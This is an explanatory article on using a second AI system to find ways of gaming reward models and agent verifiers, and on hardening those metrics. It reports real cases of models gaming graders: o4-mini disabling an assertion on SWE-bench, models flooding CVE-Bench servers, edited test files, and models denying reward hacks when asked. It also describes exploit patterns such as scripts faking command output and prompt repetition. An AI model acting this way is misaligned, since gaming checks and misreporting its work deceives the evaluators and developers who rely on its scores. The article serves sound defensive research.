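# Using a second AI system to find ways of gaming a performance metric, and what such tests miss

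## Why metrics are gamed and what a second system adds

Adversarial testing of a metric checks whether a computed score can be trusted. A metric is a number that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. For example, software teams count passing tests as a stand-in for whether a program works correctly, and AI developers use predicted ratings as a stand-in for helpfulness. The tester asks an AI system to earn a high score without doing what the score stands for. An output or behaviour that achieves this is called an exploit. Researchers have tried the method on the models that score chatbot answers during training, on the programs that grade AI agents (systems that work through a task over many steps, running commands and using other tools), and in fraud detection and network monitoring.

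People gamed metrics long before AI. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) retell a story, which they call "supposed", about the British authorities in colonial India offering a reward for dead cobras. In the story, some people bred cobras to kill them for the reward, and the scheme ended with more cobras than before. A dead cobra is decent evidence that there is one fewer cobra, until a reward gives people a reason to breed them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, states the general problem: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways this can happen, only one of which requires a second party with its own goals.

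An AI model gamed a metric in a similar way on SWE-bench Verified, a fixed set of automatically scored tasks in which agents repair real past bugs in open-source software. The evaluator's goal is a repaired bug, but the metric is whether the unit tests pass. In one task, an assertion (a line of code that stops the program when a condition isn't met) was failing because certain keys and values overlapped, and the bug report suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion instead and submitted that as its solution. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published the case in November 2025 as one of several in which o4-mini passed the tests without a real fix.

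### Reinforcement learning and reward models

Much of the pressure on metrics in AI comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. The designer's intention affects training only through that number. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any mess, and so could collect the reward by closing its eyes.

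For a board game the reward is easy to compute. No program computes whether an answer to a question is good, so developers train a model to predict what people would think of it. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and the reward model learns from many such pairs to give the preferred answer the higher score. In the standard recipe, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, set it out, training makes this quantity as small as possible on average:

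−log σ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, R the reward model's score, and σ an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity is close to zero when the preferred answer outscores the rejected one by a wide margin, and it grows when the order is wrong. Reinforcement learning then trains a language model to produce answers that score high on R minus a penalty for drifting far from the model's starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

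R is estimated from a limited set of comparisons. It can be accurate for answers like the ones people compared and badly wrong for unfamiliar ones, and training pushes the language model towards high R whether the answer is good or the estimate is wrong. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, write R* for the true human preference, which nobody observes, and define reward hacking as training that raises R while lowering R*. Familiar forms include giving longer answers that are no more accurate and agreeing with a user who is wrong. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, thought that a better reward model could in principle remove such loopholes. They left open whether it could in practice, and called this possibly the greatest weakness of the approach.

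### The parts of a test

The papers on adversarial testing use a confusing variety of names for what are mostly the same few components.

| Part | Role | Names in the papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target system | The AI system whose performance the metric scores | policy, agent |
| Metric | Computes the score. For agents this is usually a verifier, a program that decides whether the task is complete | reward model, verifier, grader |
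| Attacker | Searches for high scores without real performance | hacker, adversarial policy, generator |
| Reference judgement | Decides, separately from the metric, whether an output deserved its high score | gold reward, judge |
| Detector (some designs) | Learns to tell exploits from real performance | auditor |
| Repair agent (some designs) | Changes the metric so that known exploits stop working | fixer |

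The attacker takes the target system's place rather than acting on it. It does the same task under the same conditions, and its output is scored by the same metric. Some researchers train an attacker by rewarding an ordinary language model for exploits. Others only instruct an existing model to look for shortcuts. Either way, the aim is to find loopholes before the target system finds them during training or evaluation.

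A high score from the attacker doesn't by itself show that the metric was gamed, because the attacker may have done the task properly. Telling the two apart requires a reference judgement from outside the metric, since the metric's reliability is what is being tested. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked real reward models, they used human annotators and two large language models as the reference. In their artificial experiments, they instead chose one strong reward model as the "gold" standard and defined its scores as correct. This makes it clear whether the attacker gamed the metric, but only within the artificial setup.

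Beigi and colleagues train a detector alongside the attacker, then use it during RLHF to cut the reward for suspicious answers. Unlike the reference judgement, this detector has to work on outputs that no person will check. It can make mistakes of its own, so somebody has to test it against a reference too.

Repair agents harden a metric, which means changing it so that known exploits fail while honest work still passes. The second condition is necessary because a verifier that rejects everything would also block every exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a solver, a model that attempts the task honestly after each repair. The repair is kept only if the solver passes.

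### One exploit, from discovery to confirmation

In one example from the audit by Zhong and colleagues, a server has to take browser screenshots at three screen sizes. The agent must install and configure a dummy display driver so that a standard query command lists all three sizes. The researchers gave models this task and told them to pass the verifier without solving it. The models couldn't read the verifier's source code, so they are usually called blind attackers, as opposed to verifier-aware attackers, which can read it.

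One attacker replaced the query command with a short script that printed the three expected lines. The verifier accepted the output, even though the attacker had not configured a virtual display.

The run was still only a candidate exploit, so a language model acting as judge examined the record of the attacker's actions to decide whether it had cheated or solved the task. Solving the task was common, even though the researchers had told every attacker to cheat. Of the 4,848 runs that passed a verifier across the whole audit, the judge classed only 75% as exploits. Zhong and colleagues checked the judge by hand on the first 49 environments with a confirmed exploit and found no false alarms. Because they checked only exploits the judge had already accepted, they could not estimate how many real exploits it had mistaken for honest work.

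Other attackers passed the same task in different ways. One used empty software packages with the right names, and another used a dummy process with the right label. A repair that verifies the query command would block neither exploit. So a test that stops at the first confirmed exploit provides little evidence about how sound the verifier is, and designs with a repair agent run the attacker again after each repair.

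### How this differs from ordinary red-teaming

Red-teaming in AI usually means deliberately trying to make a system do harm, so that its developers can fix the weakness before release. It often involves a second AI system too. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for a chatbot, ran the replies through a classifier that detects offensive content, and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) describes a collection of 38,961 attacks and mainly compares which types of model become harder to push into harmful output as they grow.

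In both cases, the attacks test the target system's behaviour, and an attack succeeds when the system produces something it should have refused to produce. When the attacks test a metric instead, they can succeed with harmless output. A chatbot shouldn't refuse to write a script that prints three screen sizes. The fault lies with the verifier that mistook the script for a working display, and training the chatbot to refuse requests would not fix the verifier.

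The study by Perez and colleagues also has a metric, the classifier, but they used it as the measuring instrument. An adversarial test of the classifier would look for replies that it flags but a human reader finds harmless. The two kinds of test can use nearly all the same machinery, though they address different questions.

### Origins

The idea of improving one model by training another against it owes a lot to *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014). In that paper, a generator turns random noise into artificial samples, such as images of handwritten digits, and a discriminator outputs the probability that a sample came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two to counterfeiters and police, each improving because the other does. In practice, training alternates between a few updates to the discriminator and one to the generator.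 They proved that, under idealised assumptions, the contest has a single solution, in which the generator reproduces the real data exactly and the discriminator outputs ½ for every sample.

This result is ideal for someone who wants realistic images, but not for someone who wants a reliable detector, since a detector that always answers ½ detects nothing. Adversarial tests of metrics use the same kind of contest to produce either a list of the metric's faults or a detector that still works at the end. They also need the reference judgement, which the original design didn't need because the real data served as the standard.

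Two years later, Amodei and colleagues applied this idea to rewards. They observed that a learning system is in effect an adversary of its reward function, which is at a disadvantage because it is static and can't respond. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, so that it could search for situations that the learning system rates as high-reward but a human labels as low-reward. They likened this to generative adversarial networks. They added that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the system it checks, and meeting that condition is still difficult.

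The proposal takes up one paragraph in a list of possible remedies. Bukharin and colleagues noted in 2025 that the people who proposed it had never implemented it, and judged that relying on human annotators as proposed would be expensive and difficult. In Bukharin and colleagues' own version, a second reward model helps the attacker find likely errors.

### Cheating in current evaluations

Reward hacking was for some years mainly a worry for people who train AI systems, but it now also affects the people who measure them. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code, though they disavowed such strategies when asked.

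Hamin and Edelman give a more systematic account for CAISI, a centre at NIST. They describe how CAISI built an AI tool to search the transcripts of its own past evaluations, with human reviewers validating each successful case. They define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. The definition does not depend on what the model understood, because CAISI holds that only the evaluator's intent matters to a measurement's validity. CAISI adds that loopholes also make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that follow the spirit of the instructions.

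CAISI distinguishes solution contamination, where the model gets information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The disabled assertion and the CVE-Bench cases were both grader gaming. CVE-Bench requires a model to attack a server through one specified software flaw. Several models instead overwhelmed the server with generic traffic, and the scoring program recorded a success because it checked only for the attack's effect.

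| Benchmark | Type of cheating | Share of logs with a success due to cheating (lower bound) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

These rates are low, and the highest comes from a set of only 15 tasks, a few of which had loopholes that several models found. Attempts were much more frequent. On Cybench, every model tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a solution, but none of the guesses worked. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the test files, but this didn't raise their scores because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

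The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found the same behaviour in newer models. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), every model tested tried to cheat in some of AISI's cybersecurity tasks. AISI reviews transcripts by hand and believes that its published results include no successful cheating. It found no clear relation between capability and the rate of attempts, whereas CAISI cites work by researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic in which more capable models generally cheated more. That work used deliberately impossible tasks, so both findings may be right.

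A reviewer reading transcripts can find an exploit only after some model has used it. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as its main argument for attacking benchmarks before anyone uses them. CAISI's logs record what models did while mostly trying to solve the task, whereas an attacker looks for loopholes on purpose. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models look for loopholes in 1,860 agent tasks and confirmed exploits in 22% of them. That rate can't be compared directly with CAISI's, which counts logs rather than tasks and comes from different benchmarks. But a low rate of cheating in ordinary use is weak evidence that a verifier is sound.

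## Training an attacker against a reward model

The simplest way to attack a reward model is to run ordinary RLHF for too long. Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech tried this, training for three times as many steps as gave the best results, and found few exploits. Many of the answers were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. An attacker therefore needs a different goal from the target system's. In Adv-RM, the method they published in April 2025, the attacker gets the most reward for answers that one reward model scores high and another scores low.

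### The attacker's reward

Adv-RM needs two reward models, the one under attack (R₁) and a second built for the same job (R₂). Bukharin and colleagues rescale both models' scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker starts as an ordinary chat model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each prompt x has a threshold T(x), the average score R₁ gives that chat model's answers before attack training. If an answer y scores above T(x), R₁ rates it as better than usual.

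An obvious goal for the attacker would be to maximise the disagreement between R₁ and R₂ among answers above the threshold. But both models might rate an answer highly and differ only on how highly, and such an answer is probably good. Adv-RM instead rewards a low score from R₂ in particular. The attacker's reward is:

R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y), if R₁(x, y) > T(x)

R₁(x, y) − C, otherwise

λ is a weight, typically above 1, and Bukharin and colleagues tried 8, 10 and 12. C is a constant meant to ensure that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it. Their appendix gives C as −25. In the formula as printed, that value would add 25 points to every answer that misses the threshold, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. The minus sign is almost certainly a slip, and the sensible reading is that the attacker loses 25 points.

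Take a prompt with T(x) = 0.2 and set λ to 10. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound answer | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 − 10 × 0.4 = −3.5 |
| Long answer with nonsense in the middle | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 − 10 × (−2.0) = 21.0 |
| Nonsense throughout | −0.8 | −2.5 | −0.8 − 25 = −25.8 |

Only the second answer is an exploit, and it earns by far the highest reward. With the sign as printed, the third would earn −0.8 + 25 = 24.2, and the attacker would learn to write plain nonsense that R₁ already scores low. With λ at 10, nearly all of the reward comes from lowering R₂'s score, and R₁ matters mainly through the threshold.

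During training, the attacker writes four answers to each prompt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Bukharin and colleagues collect these answers and filter them. They keep an answer only if it beats T(x) and its value of R₁ − λR₂ has a z-score above 1.96, meaning that it is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. If the values followed a bell curve, about one ordinary answer in 40 would pass this cut-off. Suppose ordinary answers average 0 on this quantity, with a standard deviation of 9. The long answer then has a z-score of 21 ÷ 9, or about 2.3, and the filter keeps it. If its R₂ score had been −1.5 instead of −2.0, its z-score would be about 1.8 and the filter would discard it.

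### When disagreement indicates a bad answer

No person checks these answers before they go into the collection, so the method works only if disagreement between R₁ and R₂ indicates low quality.

The argument for this has two steps. The first is that disagreement between the reward models is a sign that an answer is unfamiliar. Models trained on similar comparisons tend to give similar scores to answers like the ones in the data. On unfamiliar answers, each model's score depends more on accidents of training, such as the order of the examples, so the two scores can diverge. The second step is that unfamiliar answers are usually bad, because they differ from the expert answers in the training data. This step is weaker, since an exceptionally good answer would be unfamiliar too. The heavy weight on R₂ helps here, because it steers the attacker towards answers that at least one model scores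 poorly.

Bukharin and colleagues tested the argument in their artificial setup. They used a gold reward model to relabel a set of human comparisons, then trained two smaller reward models on the new labels with different random seeds. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attacker's answers. Disagreement is therefore informative about quality when it is very high and close to useless otherwise. A common remedy for reward hacking is to subtract the disagreement between several reward models from the reward during RLHF. This result counts against that remedy, because most of what it subtracts on ordinary answers would be noise.

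In the same setup, an attack counted as successful only if R₁ scored the answer above the average for its prompt while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. (Bukharin and colleagues call this the bottom 5%, though on a bell curve it would be the bottom 2.5%.) For each of 128 prompts, Bukharin and colleagues used the attack with the highest disagreement out of four. These attacks succeeded on 93% of training prompts and 100% of new ones. The rates for Overlong RLHF were 3% and 1%. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, never succeeded.

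They then removed parts of the method one at a time:

| Version of Adv-RM | Attacks that succeeded (strict test) |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 93% |
| Without the filter | 73% |
| With equal weights on R₁ and R₂ | 16% |
| Without the threshold | 0% |

The last row makes sense because the reward is so lopsided. Without a threshold, the attacker can presumably earn a high reward by writing text that both models score low, even though such text doesn't exploit anything.

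### Attacks on three large reward models

In the artificial setup, R₁ and R₂ were very similar, and the gold model had produced the labels for both. Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three reward models that other developers could use. All three ranked near the top of RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Each attack was a pair of answers to the same prompt, and it succeeded if the reward model scored the attacker's answer higher but the judge preferred the other one.

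Four human annotators, who didn't know which method had produced which answer, judged 50 pairs per method. Two large language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged attacks on 128 prompts. The table gives the share of attacks that each judge confirmed.

| Reward model under attack | Weakness found | Humans | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
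| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

By human judgement, synonym replacement succeeded in 13–20% of cases and overlong RLHF in 18–24%, so the trained attacker was several times more effective. Using a larger reward model offered little protection. A human reader would easily spot all three weaknesses. For example, the reward model scored answers that only repeat the question above normal ones.

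The judges disagreed sharply about the 70B model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that model judges can be fooled by the same answers as the reward model, which would make the human figure better. That's plausible for a stretch of gibberish inside a long, otherwise fluent text. Part of the gap may also come from the procedure, because an attack counted only if the model judge preferred the ordinary answer in both orders of presentation. But model judges also erred in the other direction. DeepSeek-R1 confirmed 56% of the synonym attacks on the Skywork model, while humans confirmed 20%. A tester who relied on one model judge could have reached quite different conclusions. The human figures are also uncertain, with standard errors of about 5 or 6 percentage points for the two Nemotron models.

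Bukharin and colleagues found that exploits for one reward model mostly failed on the others, with weak transfer involving the Skywork model and none between the two Nemotron models. This is poor evidence that the models have few weaknesses in common, because the method favours exploits that don't transfer. In the attack on the 340B model, the 70B model served as R₂, so the attacker was looking for answers that the 70B model scored low. An exploit that worked on both would have earned the attacker very little reward, so the search passes over weaknesses the two models share. The result does show that a collection of exploits from one reward model is no substitute for attacking the next one directly.

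### Retraining on the exploits

To harden the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each exploit with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, choosing one that R₁ scores above the average for ordinary answers. They label the ordinary answer as preferred and the exploit as rejected. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch with the usual loss, and train a new attacker against it. They stopped after two rounds, when the attack no longer worked.

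The labels need no human annotation, but some will be wrong. Whenever the attacker's answer is as good as the ordinary one, the new reward model learns to penalise a good answer. Human annotators were not convinced by about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models, so this is a concern for models like those. Bukharin and colleagues retrained only much smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters, which were slightly more accurate on RewardBench than conventional ones (84.0% against 83.3%).

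The main benefit of the hardened reward model is that RLHF can run longer before quality falls. The target system kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as with a conventional reward model, although in the artificial setup the best target system reached during training was only slightly better. If quality collapses soon after its peak, developers have to stop at nearly the right moment, using only the unreliable score and some expensive spot checks.

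In the artificial setup, about 1,000 exploits gave the best results, and larger numbers made the target system worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits are so similar that a reward model trained on too many of them overfits. A third round of attack and retraining also added little.

Two rounds of Adv-RM triple the compute of standard RLHF, from 224 hours on NVIDIA's A100 chips to 672. Standard RLHF uses 32 hours for the reward model and 192 for the target system. Each round of Adv-RM adds as much compute as a complete standard run, with 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new reward model.

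Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for wrongly scored answers without training an attacker with reinforcement learning. A language model proposes likely next words, which keeps the answer readable, and they use the reward model's own score to choose among them. To get bad answers with high scores, they start from a model trained on reversed preferences and favour words that raise the score. They also start from a normal model and favour words that lower the score, which produces good answers with low scores. Adv-RM never looks for this second kind of error. These errors aren't exploits, but a reward model that marks down good work also misdirects training.

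Pathmanathan and Huang created variants of only 5% of the training pairs and added those the reward model scored wrongly to the training data, with correct labels. The retrained reward models were more robust on average across four kinds of change to the answers (padding, repetition, misspelling and capitalisation), although they were slightly less robust to capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered answers fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so these drops amount to about three and nine pairs and may be noise.

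Reward models that check a solution step by step have a similar problem, because a checker trained on a fixed set of mistakes tends to miss newer and subtler ones. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, trains the checker against an opponent.

### What the hardened model has been hardened against

The attack stops working after two rounds, but this result covers only one kind of attacker. Adv-RM's attacker starts as a chat model, writes more or less readable text, and relies on R₂ to guide its search.

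Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) drop both restrictions in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. Their attacker trains only on the score from the reward model it attacks, and a fixed substitution scrambles the attacker's text before the reward model reads it. The resulting text is gibberish in a mixture of languages and code. The study needs no careful reference judgement because anyone can see that the text doesn't answer the prompt. A response counted as a success if it outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

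With one substitution, 97.6% of the attacker's responses succeeded against the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, and with another, all 800 did. The attacker's gibberish averaged 33.6 points with the first substitution and 43.8 with the second, compared with 17.5 for the GPT-5 answers. Random gibberish averaged −3.4 and never succeeded, so the reward model doesn't overrate all strange text. The attacker had to find particular patterns, and only about 1% of its responses succeeded before training.

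Zhang and colleagues call this a fundamental vulnerability in using reward models as training targets, which seems stronger than the experiment supports. They scrambled the text and switched off the drift penalty, which in normal RLHF keeps the target system close to fluent language. With the penalty on, a target system might never produce anything like these patterns. The experiment does show that a reward model can rank at the top of a benchmark of ordinary answers and still make enormous errors on other text. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work whether retraining on the gibberish would help.

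A reward model hardened against one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, criticize researchers for usually testing a hardened model only against the attack used to harden it, and note that Bukharin and colleagues didn't try standard attacks on theirs. The paper treats reward models together with the models that search engines use to rank passages. All of these models score texts, so an attack on any of them succeeds when a worse text scores higher than a better one.

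For reward models, they took 100 prompts on which every model initially ranked the answers correctly. They then edited the rejected answers step by step until one outscored the preferred answer or 512 steps had passed. Separately, they inserted unrelated sentences into good answers and counted any rise in the score as a success. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| What the reward model trained against | Simple typing and word errors | Word swaps guided by the model's internals | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences |
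| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Guided word swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Several methods combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against guided swaps helped against simple errors but barely changed the success of inserted sentences. None of the treatments did much against plausible word swaps. The high success rates partly reflect the size of the search, which tried 256 candidates at every step. Treatment looks more effective when measured by the number of steps. The combined model withstood an average of 276 simple edits, compared with 98 for the untreated model. For plausible swaps the increase was smaller, from 49 to 83.

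Tamber and colleagues also used their hardened reward models in RLHF. A language model acting as judge narrowly preferred the resulting target systems to those trained with an untreated reward model. They won about 46% of comparisons and lost between 39% and 43%. They also drifted less from their starting point. These results agree in direction with those of Bukharin and colleagues, though the two groups used quite different attacks to produce their training data. Retraining on exploits seems to help RLHF even when a determined attacker can still easily exploit the reward model.

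### Testing the target system and its reward model together

All of these studies attack the reward model on its own. But an error in the reward model does the most damage where the target system already tends to misbehave, because training then reinforces the misbehaviour. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for cases where both the target system and the reward model fail.

ARES uses a language model called the Safety Mentor as its attacker. The Safety Mentor combines a harmful topic with a persona, a goal and a tactic to write a request that looks legitimate, along with one harmful and one safe answer. The target system replies to the request, and a judge model rates the reply from 0 (safe) to 5. The reward model scores the two prepared answers, which shows whether it would reward the harmful one. Each request therefore tests both the target system, as in ordinary red-teaming,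 and the metric. When a combination works, ARES draws it and related ones more often.

Cases where the attack exposed an error by the reward model go into that model's retraining data. Requests that drew a harmful reply go into the target system's, and cases where both systems failed go into both. Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first and then retrain the target system using the repaired model's scores, because the old scores would reinforce some of the behaviour they want to remove.

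They tested this on a small target system with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The discovery rate, or how often the search exposed a failure, fell from 63.5% to 4.3% after the repair. The reward model's average safety score on RewardBench rose from 93.2% to 97.6%, while its chat and reasoning scores barely changed. However, its accuracy on harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 95.2% to 93.4%, and the target system refused 10% of such requests, up from 7%.

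The drop to 4.3% is weaker evidence of a comprehensive repair than Liang and colleagues take it to be, because the second search used the same method as the first and would miss the same things. ARES covers only single text requests within a fixed list of topics and tactics, and Liang and colleagues say they did not design it against optimised strings like those Tamber and colleagues study. Results on outside tests are more convincing. On HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, the share of fully safe replies rose from 75% to 95%, while a much larger general-purpose safety dataset raised it only to 88%.

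The results give a rough indication of whether the reward model needed repairing at all. The target system reached 86% on HarmBench when it alone was retrained, using 3,000 successful requests and the original reward model. It reached 91% when the reward model was repaired too, with only 2,000 examples. The judge model is unlikely to explain the gap. Three security researchers checked 100 of its ratings and agreed with all of its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones, and the target system was trained on the reward model's scores rather than the judge's.

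## Training an attacker and a detector together

Beigi and colleagues train a detector to catch the answers a reward model overrates, leaving the reward model itself unchanged, whereas Bukharin and colleagues and Liang and colleagues retrain it. Their method, Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA), first trains the detector and an attacker against each other, then runs RLHF with the detector's output built into the reward. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used Llama-2-7B. A later version uses Llama-3.1-8B and adds many experiments that change one part of the method at a time.

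### What the attacker and the detector optimise

When a reward model processes a prompt and an answer, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then condenses them into one score. The detector is a small neural network that takes 4,096 of these activations as input, rather than the answer itself, and outputs A, the estimated probability that the answer is genuine. Two answers can get the same score for different reasons, and the activations may still show the difference.

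The attacker earns the reward model's score plus a bonus for looking genuine:

R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y)

As in ordinary RLHF, training also penalizes drifting far from the starting model. Beigi and colleagues set λ to 0.5. Since A is below 1, its logarithm is negative, so the "bonus" is a deduction that shrinks toward zero as the detector's confidence rises and A approaches 1. The scores below are invented.

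| Answer | R | A | Attacker's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sound answer | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.05) = 0.77 |
| Obvious exploit | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 + 0.5 × (−3.00) = −0.50 |
| Disguised exploit | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 + 0.5 × (−0.22) = 0.89 |

The disguised exploit earns the highest reward, as intended. But an excellent answer with the same R and A would earn just as much, because the formula gives no extra reward for cheating. The attacker ends up with exploits only where they are easier to find than good answers.

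Beigi and colleagues tried two other objectives. Subtracting λ(1 − A) instead of adding λ log A lowered the yield of verified exploits from 0.71 to 0.63. That version deducts at most λ, however obvious the exploit, whereas the deduction from λ log A has no limit. Multiplying R by a power of A, as they later do for the target system, lowered the yield to 0.44. They attribute this to good answers scoring well on the product, which draws the attacker towards ordinary good behaviour. But good answers score well on the default formula too, so this can't be the full explanation. The logarithm of R × A² is log R + 2 log A, which puts much more weight on looking genuine than λ = 0.5 does, and that may lead the attacker to stop cheating.

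### Labelling exploits without a human

Generative adversarial networks count everything the generator produces as fake. Applying that rule here would teach the detector to flag good answers, because some of the attacker's answers are good. These therefore have to be separated from the rest, which Beigi and colleagues do without human labels.

They use the geometry of the activations. Each set of activations is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the answers people preferred lie in a certain direction from the ones they rejected. The direction is local, meaning that it can differ from one region of the space to another. Geometric alignment, C, measures how well an attacker's answer follows the local preference direction. Excess reward, G, measures how far its score exceeds a reference level. The exploit score combines them:

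S = (1 − C) × G

Suppose two answers both have G = 1. If the first has C = 0.2, its score S is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and it looks like an exploit because it gained a lot of reward by moving in a direction that has little to do with what people preferred. If the second has C = 0.9, its score is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and it looks like a real improvement. An answer with no excess reward has S = 0 whatever its direction, as it should, because it hasn't exploited the reward model.

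Because S is the product of G and 1 − C, a large G can also make up for a small 1 − C. An answer with G = 3 and C = 0.9 gets S = 0.3, while an answer with G = 0.3 and C = 0.2 gets 0.24. So unless G is capped, an outstanding answer could look more suspicious than a minor exploit.

A more serious limitation is that C depends on the same preference data as the reward model. If the people who compared answers tended to prefer flattering ones, flattery lies along the preference direction, so C is high and S stays low. The detector would then learn to treat flattery as genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that failures aligned with the preference direction, or caused by flaws in the preference data, may need other remedies. Human raters may well have rewarded two of the behaviours they study, agreeing with the user and writing at length.

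None of this is necessary when the truth can be checked. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, for example, the opponent corrupts correct reasoning steps, and the payoffs depend on whether a step is actually valid. The answers to most questions people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way.

The detector is trained on the labels with two objectives. One penalises wrong probabilities, and the other, a contrastive objective, groups genuine answers together in the detector's internal space and moves exploits away from them. On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector reached an average AUC of 0.82 with both objectives, 0.76 with the probability objective alone and 0.73 with the contrastive objective alone. AUC is the chance that the detector rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

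### Keeping the contest stable

The attacker's and detector's goals depend on each other and keep changing, unlike in ordinary training, where the goal is fixed. If the detector improves too quickly, every exploit receives a large deduction and the attacker gets little information about which ones come close to working. If the attacker improves too quickly, the detector's output becomes meaningless and the bonus no longer guides training. The two can also cycle, with the attacker switching to a new exploit, the detector adapting and losing its ability to catch the old one, and the attacker switching back.

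ARA deals with these problems separately. It alternates between the two systems, updating the attacker five times for each update to the detector, so the attacker has time to respond before the detector changes again. It also stores 1,000 past examples in a replay buffer and mixes them into the detector's training, which makes it harder for an old exploit to work again. The attacker trains against a slowly updated copy of the detector, so sudden changes in the detector reach the attacker gradually. Each update keeps 99.5% of the copy and blends in 0.5% of the current detector, so the copy takes about 140 updates to move halfway to the detector's new state.

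Beigi and colleagues varied these settings on Llama-3.1-8B, then trained a target system with each resulting detector.

| Setting | Detector's AUC | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 0.82 | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |
| 3 attacker updates per detector update | 0.78 | 40.6% | 174 | 24.1% |
| 10 attacker updates per detector update | 0.79 | 38.2% | 167 | 22.2% |
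| Replay buffer of 250 | 0.77 | 40.7% | 179 | 25.0% |
| Faster copy (99% kept) | 0.80 | 38.1% | 166 | 21.5% |
| No warm-up period | 0.77 | 40.5% | 181 | 25.5% |

Every change made the results worse, but none caused a collapse. Joint training seems to tolerate moderate errors in its settings, at least on a model of this size. These results aren't evidence that it would avoid collapse without a replay buffer or a slow copy at all.

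Raising λ, the weight on looking genuine, from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered code gaming slightly, to 17.5%, but it also lowered helpfulness from 78.6 to 73.9. A detector trained against very well-disguised exploits probably flags some good answers as well.

### Scaling the reward by the detector's output

Once the contest is over, Beigi and colleagues freeze the detector and train a target system on a gated reward:

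R(x, y) × A(x, y)^γ

The exponent γ sets how severe the gate is. At γ = 0 the second factor is always 1, and the training is ordinary RLHF. The best values in the experiments were 2 for both sycophancy and length, and 3 for code gaming.

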